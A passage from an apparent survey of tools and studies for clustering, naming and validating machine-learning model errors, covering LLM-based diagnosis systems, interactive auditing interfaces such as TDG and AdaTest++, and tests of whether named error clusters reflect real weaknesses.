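On the math problems, GPT-4o diagnosed 88% of the 17 failures correctly, but its groups barely matched the annotator's (ARI 0.04). Its categories, such as "Calculation Error in Financial Estimation" and "Miscalculation in Time Estimation", sorted the failures largely by the subject of the problem. The annotator's diagnoses described the mistake itself, such as a wrong formula or a missing multiplication. Grouping by written diagnosis can therefore have the same problem as general-purpose embeddings, which also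 sort by subject.

### Agreement with people

To test the diagnoses, Chirkova and colleagues annotated 297 failures from 12 datasets themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then judged whether each machine diagnosis described the same failure as the human one. GPT-4o matched the human diagnosis 66% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash 65%, and the best open model, Qwen-2.5-32B, 69%. The match rates above are approximate, because strong commercial models such as Claude agreed with a human judge on what counted as a match only 85% to 90% of the time in a sample of 50 cases.

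GPT-4o's accuracy varied widely by task. It got 32 of 34 right on pizza orders, where the output has a strict format, but only 4 of 21 on questions from lifestyle forums. In some of those mismatches, GPT-4o and the annotator described the same failure at different depths. For example, the annotator wrote that a response had hit its length limit, while GPT-4o wrote that it gave an incomplete overview. Both were true, but a developer would know to raise the limit only from the annotator's description.

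Real failures are probably harder than these, because the annotators skipped responses with several issues, reference answers that looked wrong, and cases they lacked the expertise to judge. The paper also doesn't report how often two people would write the same diagnosis, so it is hard to say how much of the missing third is due to the judging model's errors.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report a much higher figure for ErrorMap, but their 91.1% is the share of diagnoses that a second model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged to explain the error correctly. Accepting a plausible explanation is easier than arriving at the same one independently, and GPT-4o's explanation of the Ronaldo failure was plausible enough that Qwen-2.5-7B produced it too. To check the categories, they had the second model choose between the assigned category and a random one. It chose the assigned category 92% of the time, but guessing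 would have scored 50%, and a random alternative is often easy to rule out. So the gap between 66% and 91% doesn't show that ErrorMap's diagnoses are better, although they may be.

ErrorMap did make one comparison with human work. MMLU-Pro, which introduced a hard multiple-choice benchmark, had sorted GPT-4o's errors by hand and attributed 39% to reasoning and 35% to missing knowledge. ErrorMap's categories had similar shares. But similar totals can hide a lot of disagreement. In Chirkova and colleagues' biomedical questions, the annotator put 12 failures under "no verbatim match" and GPT-4o put 13 under the equivalent category, but only nine failures were in both groups.

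The 2025 study of CLEAR did not compare it with human annotators. Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer (2026), in *Agentic CLEAR*, made that comparison for a later version that analyses AI agents. They used 117 agent runs in which people had already labelled the errors, and mapped CLEAR's issues to 12 of the human categories. They scored the match by F1, which combines the share of predicted categories that were right with the share of true categories found. With GPT-5 as the judging model, F1 was 0.497 over all labels pooled, compared with 0.459 for a baseline that always predicted the four most common categories. When every category counted equally, GPT-5 scored 0.459 and the baseline 0.199, so GPT-5's advantage was mainly in finding rarer errors. They call this strong alignment, which seems generous, especially as the scores also count issues that only partly matched a human category.

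### Whether a second run gives the same groups

An auditor who reruns the analysis after a fix needs to know that any change in the counts comes from the fix. Chirkova and colleagues averaged their clustering results over three runs, and the ARI with the annotator's grouping typically varied by about 0.05. They didn't compare the runs with one another, and two runs with the same score could have had quite different categories.

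Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reran ErrorMap's diagnoses with reworded prompts and read 100 of the resulting pairs of error titles. In 45% of the pairs, the two titles shared a concept that one stated only in part, and in 30% they differed mainly in how specific they were. In the remaining 25%, they named different errors. Some disagreement is unavoidable. If a model writes that mRNA carries amino acids to the ribosome, it may have a fact wrong or may have confused two molecules, and either title would be reasonable.

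The list of categories was more stable than the individual diagnoses. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used ErrorMap to build ErrorAtlas, a standard list of 17 categories, from about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. The most common category was "Missing Required Element", with 15.6% of failures. When they repeated the process with a reworded prompt and a sample 50% larger, they recovered 88% of the categories. With a smaller model and half the original sample, they recovered 52%, including eight of the ten most common. They matched the lists by hand, and did so fairly loosely. For example, they paired "Unit Conversion Error" with "Incorrect Data Handling".

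CLEAR's stability is unknown. Yehudai and colleagues list the same nine issues for Mixtral on the math problems twice, apparently from the same setup, but calculation errors affect 13.2% of answers in one list and 7.4% in the other. They don't explain the difference. An auditor who saw such a drop after retraining would probably think the model had improved. The safest approach is to keep the categories, judging model and prompts the same, and run the unchanged target model twice to see how much the counts vary.

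### CLEAR's dashboard and its users

CLEAR is the only one of the three systems with an interactive interface. The opening view lists each issue with the share of responses it affects. The auditor can filter by score and by combinations of issues, for instance to find responses with a logical error but no calculation error. A comparison view shows how the filter changes the frequency of the other issues. From there, the auditor can open a single response and read it beside the prompt, the critique and the issues CLEAR matched to it.

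In a shorter conference version of *CLEAR*, Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2026) report that twelve AI practitioners and researchers tried the dashboard on results from three datasets and then filled in a questionnaire. Nine of them normally inspected outputs by hand. Participants' average ratings out of 5 were 4.33 for usefulness, 4.25 for saving time, 4.16 for revealing issues that users would have overlooked, and a lower 3.83 for trust. About three quarters said they would act on the results or consider doing so. Some participants found the issues vague or couldn't tell which mattered most, and some asked for severity ratings.

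These ratings are opinions about a tool participants had just tried on somebody else's data. The study had no timing measurements, no comparison group using a different tool, and no check on whether the issues participants believed in were real. A clearly named diagnosis would probably have raised the ratings even if it was wrong.

### What is left for the auditor

The auditor still has to check diagnoses, merge or rename categories, and decide what counts as a failure. The three systems support these jobs unevenly:

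| System | Checking diagnoses | Merging or renaming categories | Deciding what counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge | Read them in the output; no interface | Edit the finished report by hand | Choose the metric and describe it in the prompt |
| CLEAR | Read each critique beside its response; no way to correct it | Not in the dashboard; supply a new list and rerun | Set the judging criteria; filter by score |
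| ErrorMap | Read the completed form for each failure; no interface | Edit the list, then rerun the assignment step | Set the score below which a response has failed |

Deciding what counts as a failure can matter more than any later step. Yehudai and colleagues ran CLEAR twice on the same model's answers to technical support questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o flagged 48.1% of the answers when given general instructions and 81.5% when given stricter criteria specific to the task. With the stricter criteria, it found more unsupported claims but missed the problem of answers breaking off abruptly, which it had found with the general instructions. Choosing between the two sets of criteria requires someone who knows what the answers are for, because neither percentage is the model's true failure rate.

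In 2025, Yehudai and colleagues described letting users correct the issues as future work. The page for IBM's *CLEAR* software now describes dashboards for exploring, filtering and opening individual failures, but doesn't mention editing them. An auditor who spots a wrong diagnosis there has to record it somewhere else.

Researchers who need reliable categories have put people back into the process. For *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro proposed common error patterns, and the researchers then read some of the records and refined the list. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) used closer supervision: GPT-5.2 labelled a sample of 1,000 errors, and a person approved or rejected every new category, merge and change to a description. An expert then arranged the approved categories into the final list. This takes much longer than opening a finished dashboard, but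 a reviewer who knows how the scoring program works could reject "Partial Match Error" before anyone tried to fix it.

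## Reading, splitting and renaming a cluster

An algorithm can group similar errors, but a person still has to work out what they have in common. He et al. built an interface for this into TDG and tested it with twelve people, who sorted the errors in a cluster and then added more of the same kind.

### TDG's controls

The interface lists the sentences in one cluster and connects to two models. The global model starts as the target model and changes when the auditor retrains it. The local model is a small model trained only on the sentences in the list, so it learns how to label this cluster and little else. The interface has six controls:

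| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Suggest | Sends the current list to GPT-3, which writes similar sentences |
| Add | Puts a suggested sentence into the list |
| Update local | Trains the local model on the list |
| Update global | Trains the global model on the list and a random sample of the original training data |
| Creative | Shows a red bar if the two models disagree about a sentence and a green bar if they agree |
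| Rename | Lets the auditor give the cluster a readable name |

The participants came from universities and companies, and all had worked with text-generating AI. Each had a 90-minute session with one high-error cluster. Two clusters came from SST and ten from MNLI. In the first part, participants read the original sentences and could divide them into sub-clusters if they noticed finer groups. In the second part, they asked for suggestions and added the useful ones. They had to click "Update global" at least once so that they would look for errors the retrained model still made.

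The instructions gave two reasons for adding a suggestion. If the local model's label was wrong, the participant corrected it and added the sentence. If the local model was right but the global model disagreed, the participant added the sentence as it was. Both tasks had only two possible labels, which leaves four cases:

| Local model | Global model | Bar | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Green | Skip |
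| Right | Wrong | Red | Add |
| Wrong | Right | Red | Correct the label and add |
| Wrong | Wrong | Green | Correct the label and add |

The bar is therefore only a rough guide. A participant who skipped every green sentence would miss the errors that both models made. In the third case, the sentence isn't an error of the target model, although adding it helps the local model. However, He et al. write elsewhere that only sentences the participant labelled differently from "the model" went into the training data. If they mean the global model, this rule would exclude the third case. A count of added sentences could overstate the number of errors found, depending on which rule the participants followed.

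### From two errors to a name

One of the MNLI clusters that He and colleagues published is named "Suspicion v.s. Fact". They print two errors from it. In both, the target model wrongly answered that the second sentence follows from the first.

One is the pair about Americans who suspected that Communists had infiltrated Washington. In the other, the first sentence describes an analysis of the alternatives to a final rule "which were considered", such as an exemption for small entities, and the second says that the rule is subject to change.

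To name this cluster, comparing the two sentences within each pair is more useful than looking for a subject the pairs share. In the Cold War pair, the first sentence reports a suspicion and the second states it as a fact, which gives the cluster its name. An auditor who looked for a shared subject might choose "US government", which fits both pairs but doesn't describe the mistake.

The name fits the other pair less well, because nobody in it suspects anything. Somebody considered some alternatives, and the second sentence treats the matter as still open. A broader name, such as "possibility v.s. fact", would arguably cover both pairs. The auditor would probably look for more sentences with verbs such as "suspect" and "fear" under the narrow name, and would also include plans, proposals and rejected options under the broader one.

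Another published cluster shows how a reasonable name can lead to contradictory labels. It is named "Having same meaning. Formal Tone v.s. Casual Tone" and includes the pair "He seemed too self-assured" and "He is very cocky". The dataset labels the second sentence as following from the first. But "seemed" is weaker than "is", so someone working on the "Suspicion v.s. Fact" cluster could easily write a similar pair and label it "does not follow". Retraining on both clusters would teach the model two different rules for "seemed".

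He et al. published names for four clusters, with two errors from each, and describe the names as their own interpretations. The participants may have chosen different names. He et al. don't report how many bugs each participant found, how many participants created sub-clusters, or whether two people would give the same cluster the same name. The study couldn't have answered the last question because only one person worked on each cluster.

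### Auditing as sensemaking

TDG's sessions start with errors that are already grouped. In *What Did My AI Learn?*, Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues describe a longer process in which people gradually work out how a model behaves. They call this sensemaking, a term from research on how analysts draw conclusions from scattered information, and divide it into four stages: surprise, schemas, hypotheses and assessment.

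One participant in Rastogi and colleagues' study went through the first three stages while auditing a question-answering system. The system answered a question by restating it, which the participant hadn't expected (surprise). They created a folder for such cases (a schema, or way of organising examples) and then suspected that the system did this regularly (a hypothesis). They later found more cases while looking for a different failure.

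Descriptions of the fourth stage, assessment, differ. Rastogi et al. treat it as judging the likely impact of the model as a whole, and left it out of their study. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) treats it as checking the hypotheses. It also automates the schema stage by grouping inputs according to which models gave matching predictions. TDG automates most of the schema stage too, but its auditors can still change the groups.

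The stages don't have to come in order. An auditor who already suspects that a model is biased can start with a schema and look for examples to put in it.

The evidence for this account is fairly limited. Cabrera and colleagues used the four stages to design AIFinnity, a tool for analysing models that combine images and text, and then watched ten data scientists use it to choose an image-captioning model. They found that the tool's workflow matched how participants thought. But the tool's design encourages people to work in these stages, so the study is better evidence that the process is usable than that people would follow it without the tool.

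### What AdaTest++ adds

Rastogi and colleagues used the same four stages to redesign AdaTest, Ribeiro and Lundberg's testing tool. AdaTest already let auditors put tests into folders, but gave them no overview. The new version, AdaTest++, always displays the folders as a tree. Beside each folder, it shows the number of passing tests in green and the number of failing tests in red. In one example, the folder "Sanitation work" sits inside "Profession" and holds six tests, four of which the model fails.

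These counts help auditors see where they have looked and where failures have turned up. They cover only the tests that the auditor chose to save, so they are not error rates. Two participants didn't save arithmetic questions that the system got right, which would make its arithmetic look worse in the tree than it was.

The second addition is the "Not Sure" button. It sends doubtful tests to a separate folder, where the auditor can compare them later.

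The third is a menu of prompt templates, which help auditors tell the suggestion model what they want. Rastogi and colleagues based them on one-hour sessions with six researchers who had each studied the social effects of algorithms for more than seven years. The experts audited a sentiment classifier, first from scratch and then starting from known failures. Three audited it as a general-purpose model and three as a model for employee reviews.

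The experts worked in two main ways. Sometimes they started from what they already knew, such as language models' tendency to mishandle negation or repeat religious stereotypes. At other times they started from a failure and guessed its cause. One noticed that the classifier had labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and suspected that it would misread other sentences that start well and end badly. Another formed a similar hypothesis from a sentence about employees who try their best but are always late.

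The five templates cover both ways of working. An auditor can ask for:

1. tests of a certain type or style about a certain subject, such as stereotypes about religion;
2. tests that use a particular phrase;
3. tests that fill a gap in a sentence, such as "The employee gives their best effort but" followed by a mild fault;
4. tests similar to a few selected ones;
5. a list of the kinds of test that a subject might need.

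The third is especially useful for hypotheses because it keeps most of the sentence fixed. If the classifier fails with many different faults in the gap, the "but" is more likely to be the cause than any particular fault.

### Sorting by behaviour or by meaning

Rastogi and colleagues then tested AdaTest++ with six practitioners from one large technology company, including software engineers and project managers. After an introduction of about twenty minutes, each spent half an hour auditing a system while thinking aloud. Three audited a question-answering system based on GPT-3. The other three looked for identity-based bias in Microsoft's Azure sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive, negative or neutral.

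The question-answering group mostly sorted failures by what the system had done. Their folders included "model repeats the question", "model gives information about self" and "model cannot do math". The sentiment group sorted sentences by topic, with folders such as "Catholic" and "Islam" under religion and "IT work" under profession.

The type of output probably explains part of the difference, because a written answer can go wrong in many recognisable ways, while a classifier with three labels can only choose the wrong label. The description "neutral sentence labelled negative" would have fit a large share of the sentiment failures, so it wouldn't have divided them much.

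But the two groups also started differently. Rastogi and colleagues gave the sentiment group 13 folders for aspects of identity, such as age, ability and body type. They gave the question-answering group two example failures but no folders. Anyone who starts with a folder called "religion" is likely to add folders for particular religions. With three people per task and different starting points, the study can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the folders. A better test would give half the participants in each task a set of folders and the other half none.

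Some participants couldn't find a satisfactory way to divide the tests they had saved, and eventually gave up. Others thought of several ways and spent a long time choosing between them. Rastogi et al. don't report how many people had each problem, but either would have used up a noticeable part of the thirty-minute session.

Participants also struggled to turn a hunch into a prompt. One wanted sentences about bias against Mormons that were still neutral statements of fact. They were sure there was "a goldmine in here somewhere" but didn't know how to phrase the prompt. Another could think only of yes-or-no questions, which weren't producing failures. Participants had trouble deciding when they had enough evidence to accept a hypothesis, and sometimes looked only for examples that supported it.

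### Why one tree can't hold both orders

One of the six experts said it was important to organise failures by both behaviour and meaning. This is awkward in a single tree because each test has only one place in it.

The sentence about the wedding belongs under "friendship" by meaning, and the one about the late employees belongs under "work". They belong together by behaviour, under something like "good start, bad ending". An auditor who sorts by meaning has no folder showing how often the classifier fails on such sentences, while one who sorts by behaviour can't see how it does on sentences about work.

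This happened in the sentiment audits too. One participant began to suspect that the classifier would "read negativity into the explanation" of a socially stigmatised situation. They tested this with sentences about criminal records, then adapted the test to religion. The evidence for this one hypothesis therefore belonged in several identity folders, and the tree had no total for it.

Sorting tests by identity and then by behaviour doesn't help much. If each of the 13 identity folders had four behaviour sub-folders, the tree would have 52 sub-folders. Participants in the sentiment task saved about 53 tests each, so the average sub-folder would hold about one test. To count a single behaviour, the auditor would still have to add up 13 sub-folders. Copying a test into two places would make the behaviour easier to find, but the test would count twice in the totals.

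Giving each test one label for its subject and another for the behaviour solves most of this problem, because the tool can then group the same tests either way. The auditor can also look at a combination of subject and behaviour when it has enough examples. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which classifies the failures of groups of AI agents, allows several labels per failure. One of its broad categories covers 3,046 records with 5,098 labels, or about 1.7 per record.

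A tool can also build a separate set of clusters for each criterion the auditor cares about. *Evalet* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this for written outputs. In the paper's example, an explanation of the immune system for a young child describes T cells shooting "microscopic guns". Evalet groups this phrase with other personification under the criterion "engagement" and with other war imagery under "age appropriateness". Each criterion has two levels of clusters, with counts of good and bad examples.

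In a study, ten practitioners found 48% more cases where the automatic evaluation was inconsistent or disagreed with their own judgment when they used the full version than when they used one that gave only overall scores and explanations. This supports showing people specific phrases, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of having several sets of groups.

Some systems avoid the problem by choosing one order in advance. In ErrorMap, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues prompt the model to name the missing skill and leave out the subject, so they prefer "Factual Error" to "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge". This makes models easier to compare across datasets, but it is less helpful to someone building a medical system, who would want to know that the factual errors were mostly about anatomy.

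### When to split a cluster

A cluster is worth splitting if its two parts need different examples or a different repair. He and colleagues' "One v.s. All" cluster is a good candidate. In one pair, "Pray be seated, mademoiselle" becomes "Please, everyone be seated", and in the other, conclusions reached in a dozen states become worldwide ones. Both pairs extend a claim to a larger group, but He and colleagues point out that the first also involves a second language. If several errors in the cluster contained French words, an auditor could test those separately. With only one such pair, it would be better to note the possibility and wait for more examples.

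Small groups are hard to name reliably. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, the two broader levels of categories stabilized quickly as records were added, but the third and finest level needed larger samples because some of its errors were rare. The taxonomy includes a third level only where the data supported one.

Clusters may also need merging. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning that has to stay faithful to a given text, grouped about 26,000 descriptions of faulty reasoning steps into 138 clusters. Six of the twenty largest were about mixing up people, things or their attributes in different fields of knowledge, and *GRACE* merged all six into one category, "Confusion". Another large cluster held every kind of faulty inference, so *GRACE* clustered it again. With the same settings, the algorithm had divided one type of mistake too finely and failed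 to divide another.

In TDG, He and colleagues estimate generalization and interference for the whole cluster before the session begins, so the figures may not hold for either part after a split. None of the six controls recalculates them. A designer could have the tool repeat the estimate after a split, provided that each part has enough examples to train on and some left over for testing.

### Whether the machine should propose names

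Suggested names save time, but they also influence what people notice. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to list the topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two worked alone and listed 14 and 21 topics, with eight in common. The other two first received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4. They listed 14 and 12 topics, mostly from GPT-4's list, and spent most of their editing time merging or removing its topics.

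The four experts later agreed on a final list of 20 topics. GPT-4's list lacked five of them, including civil society advocacy, which the experts had found in 16% of the first set of material. Each group had only two people, so individual habits could explain some of the difference, and the experts may not all have read the same interviews.

A second task gives stronger evidence. The experts assigned topics from the final list to paragraphs, sometimes while able to see GPT-4's answers. With the answers, they worked more than twice as fast, at 225 words a minute compared with 96. They also agreed with more of GPT-4's assignments, 71% compared with 44%. Choi and colleagues reasonably see this increase in agreement as a sign of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, though some of it may come from correct topics that people would otherwise have missed.

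The names also depend on which model writes them. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, had four models identify the main argument in each of 1,260 public comments on a US food-assistance rule. Averaged over five versions of the prompt, the number of different themes ranged from 137 for Mistral Medium to 237 for GPT-5.4. All four were 93% to 96% accurate at the simpler task of telling support from opposition, so label accuracy is a poor guide to how a model will divide up the material.

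Showing the suggestions later may reduce anchoring. In a smaller part of the same study, only one person labelled 40 comments before seeing any of the models' labels, then had a chance to revise. Many of the revisions introduced ideas that appeared in neither the person's first labels nor the models' labels. Najera and colleagues didn't compare this with showing the labels first. Still, asking auditors to name a cluster before they see the machine's name for it takes little extra effort.

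Designers have made very different choices about how much AI should help auditors. *WeAudit* left out AI features because of risks reported in earlier studies, although its designers suggest adding some in future. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) proposes a workflow in which AI agents help at every step, from suggesting prompts to drafting the report. *Reading, Not Thinking* falls between the two. GPT-5.2 proposed 415 labels for 1,000 errors, and people reviewed them. With that many labels, most of the human work is deciding which ones mean the same thing.

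### How to record doubt

Auditors often change their minds about what counts as an error as they read. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) call this concept evolution in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. Someone labelling spam, for example, may revise their idea of it after a few borderline emails, which makes their earlier labels inconsistent with the later ones. In five experiments, Kulesza and colleagues found that people labelled more consistently with tools that helped them define and refine the concept as they went.

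AdaTest++'s "Not Sure" folder is a simple version of this. The question-answering group put about 13% of their saved tests in it, compared with 3% for the sentiment group.

The "Not Sure" folder mixes several kinds of doubt. Participants were unsure about the correct sentiment of "She is an illegal immigrant". They were also unsure whether the system should give an opinion at all when it recommended the iPhone for its features. Another question stated that 2 times 8 is 18 and 3 times 8 is 27, then asked for 4 times 8. The system answered 32, which is correct arithmetic but doesn't address the false statements in the question. More thought might settle the first case, but the other two need a decision about what the system is supposed to do. Rastogi and colleagues also note that "Not Sure" doesn't capture disagreement between auditors, who may each be certain.

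A short reason beside each doubtful test would keep these cases apart and help when the rules change. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that developers revised their criteria while reading a model's outputs, and suggests having them reassess earlier outputs when they do. If someone decides that the system shouldn't recommend products, the auditor can use these reasons to find the iPhone question and others like it without rereading the whole folder.

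TDG's listed controls include no way to mark a sentence as doubtful. Given a suggested pair such as "He seemed too self-assured" and "He is very cocky", a participant who couldn't decide whether the second sentence follows from the first had to choose a label or leave the pair out.

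## Checking that a named cluster is a real weakness

A name such as "reviews of clubs" can fit every review in a cluster even if the model does no worse on club reviews than on reviews in general.

### Why a convincing name can be wrong

The main problem is that the cluster contains only reviews the model got wrong. Suppose a model is 94% accurate on 5,000 reviews, and also 94% accurate on the 400 club reviews among them. It still misjudges 24 club reviews. Because these share a vocabulary, an algorithm that clusters errors could easily group them together. The auditor would then see a cluster with a 100% error rate, but not the 376 club reviews that the model got right.

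Checking the name against the full evaluation set is only a partial test, because that set still includes the errors that suggested the name. Rajani and colleagues found 90% accuracy on 574 club reviews, which is about 57 errors. SEAL's clusters hold fewer than 25 texts, so up to 24 of those errors may have suggested the name. Without them, the error rate on club reviews would be about 6%, compared with 5% overall. Leaving them out overcorrects, because it removes errors but no correct predictions, so the real gap is probably between one and five percentage points. Testing the model on new club reviews would give a better estimate.

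A real gap can also have a cause other than the one in the cluster's name, such as the praise for the past in the free-beer review.

Sometimes a cluster looks like a weakness because of how the answers were scored. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorted prompts from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, into groups named after the skill they require. In a group named for inclusive and ethical communication, GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models. Many of the prompts were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. Training GPT-4 to communicate more inclusively would therefore not have addressed the cause of its low ranking.

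### Testing 180 hypotheses

The best evidence on how often people's names for clusters describe real weaknesses comes from *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), which used photographs instead of texts. The study tested a model that detects everyday objects and focused on five of them: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, it used four groups of photos from each of two clustering algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, and four groups of randomly chosen errors as a baseline, for a total of 40 algorithmic groups and 20 random ones.

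The 15 participants were computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups without knowing where the groups came from. For each group, they looked at 20 photos with the errors marked, wrote a description of where the model did worse, selected the photos that fitted it, and rated how hard it was to write. Three participants saw each group, for a total of 180 hypotheses.

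Johnson and colleagues then measured the performance gap for each hypothesis:

$$Gap(f, \Phi) = Acc(f, D) - Acc(f, \Phi)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $D$ is the set of all photos containing the object, and $\Phi$ is the subset that fits the description. A hypothesis counted as correct if the gap was more than 0.2, meaning the model was over 20 percentage points less accurate on the described photos.

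Nobody had labelled which photos showed, say, people feeding a giraffe, so the researchers used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to rank the photos by similarity to each description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fitted. For the giraffes, they required a person in the photo and food held either by the person or in the giraffe's mouth. They made these decisions without seeing the model's error rate or which algorithm had produced the group. For comparison, they used the 100 photos closest to a plain description such as "a photo of a giraffe". They dropped hypotheses with fewer than 15 fitting photos, which left 136.

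Of these, 70 (51%) were correct. The table shows the results by source and for two reruns in which Johnson and colleagues measured the gap differently.

| Source of the group | Photos fitting the description, out of 20 | Correct, main method | Correct, compared with all photos of the object | Correct, with a different search as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% | 20% | 48% |
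| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% | 53% | 89% |

The algorithms helped somewhat. Participants found the algorithms' groups easier to describe than the random ones, and the order of the three sources was the same in every rerun. In the main analysis, however, only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's 14-point lead could easily be due to chance.

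The percentages depend heavily on how they are measured. The model detected broccoli in 88% of the photos that CLIP ranked as most typical, but in 58% of all broccoli photos. A subgroup with 60% accuracy would therefore be 28 points below the first figure but 2 points above the second. So it would be wrong to tell an auditor that a Domino cluster has a 73% chance of leading to a correct name.

### A good fit is not enough

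Earlier researchers often judged a cluster by its coherence, meaning how many of its members fit one description. Among the algorithms' groups, Johnson and colleagues found no significant link between a group's coherence and whether its description was correct. The correlation between the number of fitting photos and the size of the gap was 0.08. Descriptions that fit at least 15 of the 20 photos were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the algorithms' groups.

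They suspect the algorithms' design causes this. An algorithm that looks for errors can return only the failures from a large, coherent subgroup on which the model does fine overall, as with the 24 club reviews.

With fewer than 90 hypotheses, the study was too small to rule out a modest correlation, up to about 0.3. The gaps were also noisy, since some were measured on only 15 photos, and noise makes correlations harder to detect. But even if the correlation were 0.3, coherence would be a poor substitute for measuring accuracy on new examples.

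Participants also disagreed about what they saw. All three people gave the same description for only 25% of the algorithms' groups (one was "broccoli on pizza"), and all three gave different ones for 30%. The true disagreement was probably a little higher, because Johnson and colleagues treated two descriptions as the same if either of two annotators thought so. *HiBug2* cites this kind of disagreement as one reason why the field has no standard way to evaluate such algorithms. An auditor therefore has good reason to ask a colleague to name the cluster too, and to test both names.

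### What may not carry over to text

A 20-point threshold makes little sense for an accurate text classifier. If a model is 94% accurate, no subgroup with 74% accuracy or more would count as a weakness. The club reviews would fall well short of the threshold, even at SEAL's figure of twice the normal error rate. An auditor should choose a threshold that suits the model's use, and do so before seeing the result.

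Clusters of text are probably harder to name than clusters of photos. People can take in 20 photos at a glance, but 20 reviews take several minutes to read, and the shared feature may be as subtle as whether the writer suspects something or states it. Each photo group also involved only one kind of mistake, failing to detect one particular object, but a cluster of reviews can mix positive reviews misclassified as negative with negative reviews misclassified as positive.

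Finding new examples can be easier with text if the description refers to particular words, since a keyword search can find reviews containing "nightclub". If the description is "reviews that praise the past", somebody has to read candidates or have a language model sort them.

The participants were also students looking at familiar objects. Doctors auditing a model that reads medical notes might do better, because they know which differences between notes matter. I still expect the central problem to remain, since choosing examples by their errors hides the model's successes in any kind of data.

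Zeng and colleagues provide some evidence from text, although a language model, not people, named the clusters. Their system, EvalTree, arranges a benchmark's questions in a tree, with broad skills near the top and narrower ones below. It flags a skill if accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold both on that skill and on every sufficiently large sub-skill, so it does not flag "algebra" when the model does badly only on abstract algebra. Accuracy in the flagged groups was generally below the threshold on held-out questions too. Weaknesses found in text can therefore appear again on new examples when the method counts successes as well as errors from the start.

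### Errudite's three rules

Errudite, the error-analysis tool that Wu and colleagues built in 2019, rests on three rules:

1. Define the group exactly, for instance as "questions longer than 20 words" instead of "long questions".
2. Include every example that fits the definition, whether the model got it right or wrong.
3. Test the supposed cause by changing the inputs.

Wu and colleagues tried the rules on BiDAF, a 2016 model that answers a question by selecting a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. When asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, BiDAF chose John Debney, who had arranged the 1996 version, instead of Murray Gold. A natural hypothesis is that BiDAF correctly identifies that the answer should be a person's name but selects the wrong one when the paragraph contains other names. Four of the ten people in their user study independently proposed a version of this hypothesis.

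In 192 cases, BiDAF gave a wrong answer of the right kind, such as another person or another date, when the paragraph contained more than one candidate of that kind. These cases make up 5.7% of all its errors, and at first they seem to support the idea that this is a real weakness.

When BiDAF's correct answers are counted too, the possible distractors made almost no difference to its accuracy. It got 80% of questions right when the answer was a name, a date or something similar, and 79% when the paragraph also contained another item of the same kind. Wu and colleagues also point out that BiDAF was 88% accurate when it chose an answer of the right kind, but this comparison isn't fair. Every correct answer is of the right kind, so the filter removes only errors and accuracy has to go up.

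To apply the third rule, Wu and colleagues replaced BiDAF's wrong answer in each of the 192 paragraphs with a "#" and ran the model again. The model then found the correct answer in 91 cases, chose another wrong phrase (nearly always another distractor) in 56, and picked the same place in the text, including the "#", in 45. They concluded that distractors rarely cause errors but do explain many of the errors in this group.

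The second half of that conclusion needs a control, because deleting a wrong answer gives the model another guess, which would probably fix some errors of any kind. Deleting wrong answers whose type doesn't match the question, such as a date given for a "who" question, would show how many errors another guess fixes.

The same method could help with the club reviews. An auditor could change the club to a restaurant in the free-beer review and leave the rest as it is. If the model still labels the review positive, the club is probably not the cause. The auditor could then restore the club and remove the fond memories. One review is weak evidence, but making the same two edits to twenty reviews would do much to separate the explanations. The auditor would need to reread the edited reviews, since an edit can change the correct label or produce a sentence that nobody would write. Some of Errudite's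 users worried about such side effects.

### What Errudite's users did

The user study took 90 minutes per person and involved four graduate students and six researchers or engineers from industry, all of whom had built models of this type. Wu and colleagues first asked them to recreate error groups from the paper that introduced BiDAF. One group was "imprecise answer boundaries", where the model found the right place but included too many or too few words.

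Participants rated their confidence in their versions of the error group at 4.8 out of 5, but the groups they created contained from 13.8% to 45.2% of BiDAF's errors. One participant allowed an answer to be off by up to two words on each side. Another required a high overlap with the correct answer, regardless of where the extra words fell. Both definitions are reasonable, but without an exact rule, neither participant would have known that they disagreed.

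In the second part, participants explored the model freely. One noticed that BiDAF gave overly long answers to "why" questions, and suspected the wording. He used Errudite to change "Why" to "What is the reason that" in 151 questions. The answers became shorter in 46 cases and longer in six, so the wording affected length. But answers improved in only 19 cases, so rewording would not have fixed most of the problem. An auditor who had only read the errors would probably have overestimated the effect of the wording.

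On average, participants reported about two findings and were fairly confident in them (4.0 out of 5). Those who had believed the distractor hypothesis rejected or revised it after creating similar groups. Wu and colleagues did not check the other findings and had no comparison group using ordinary methods. The study is therefore good evidence that vague definitions hide disagreement, but weaker evidence that people reach more correct conclusions with Errudite.

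### Looking for evidence against the name

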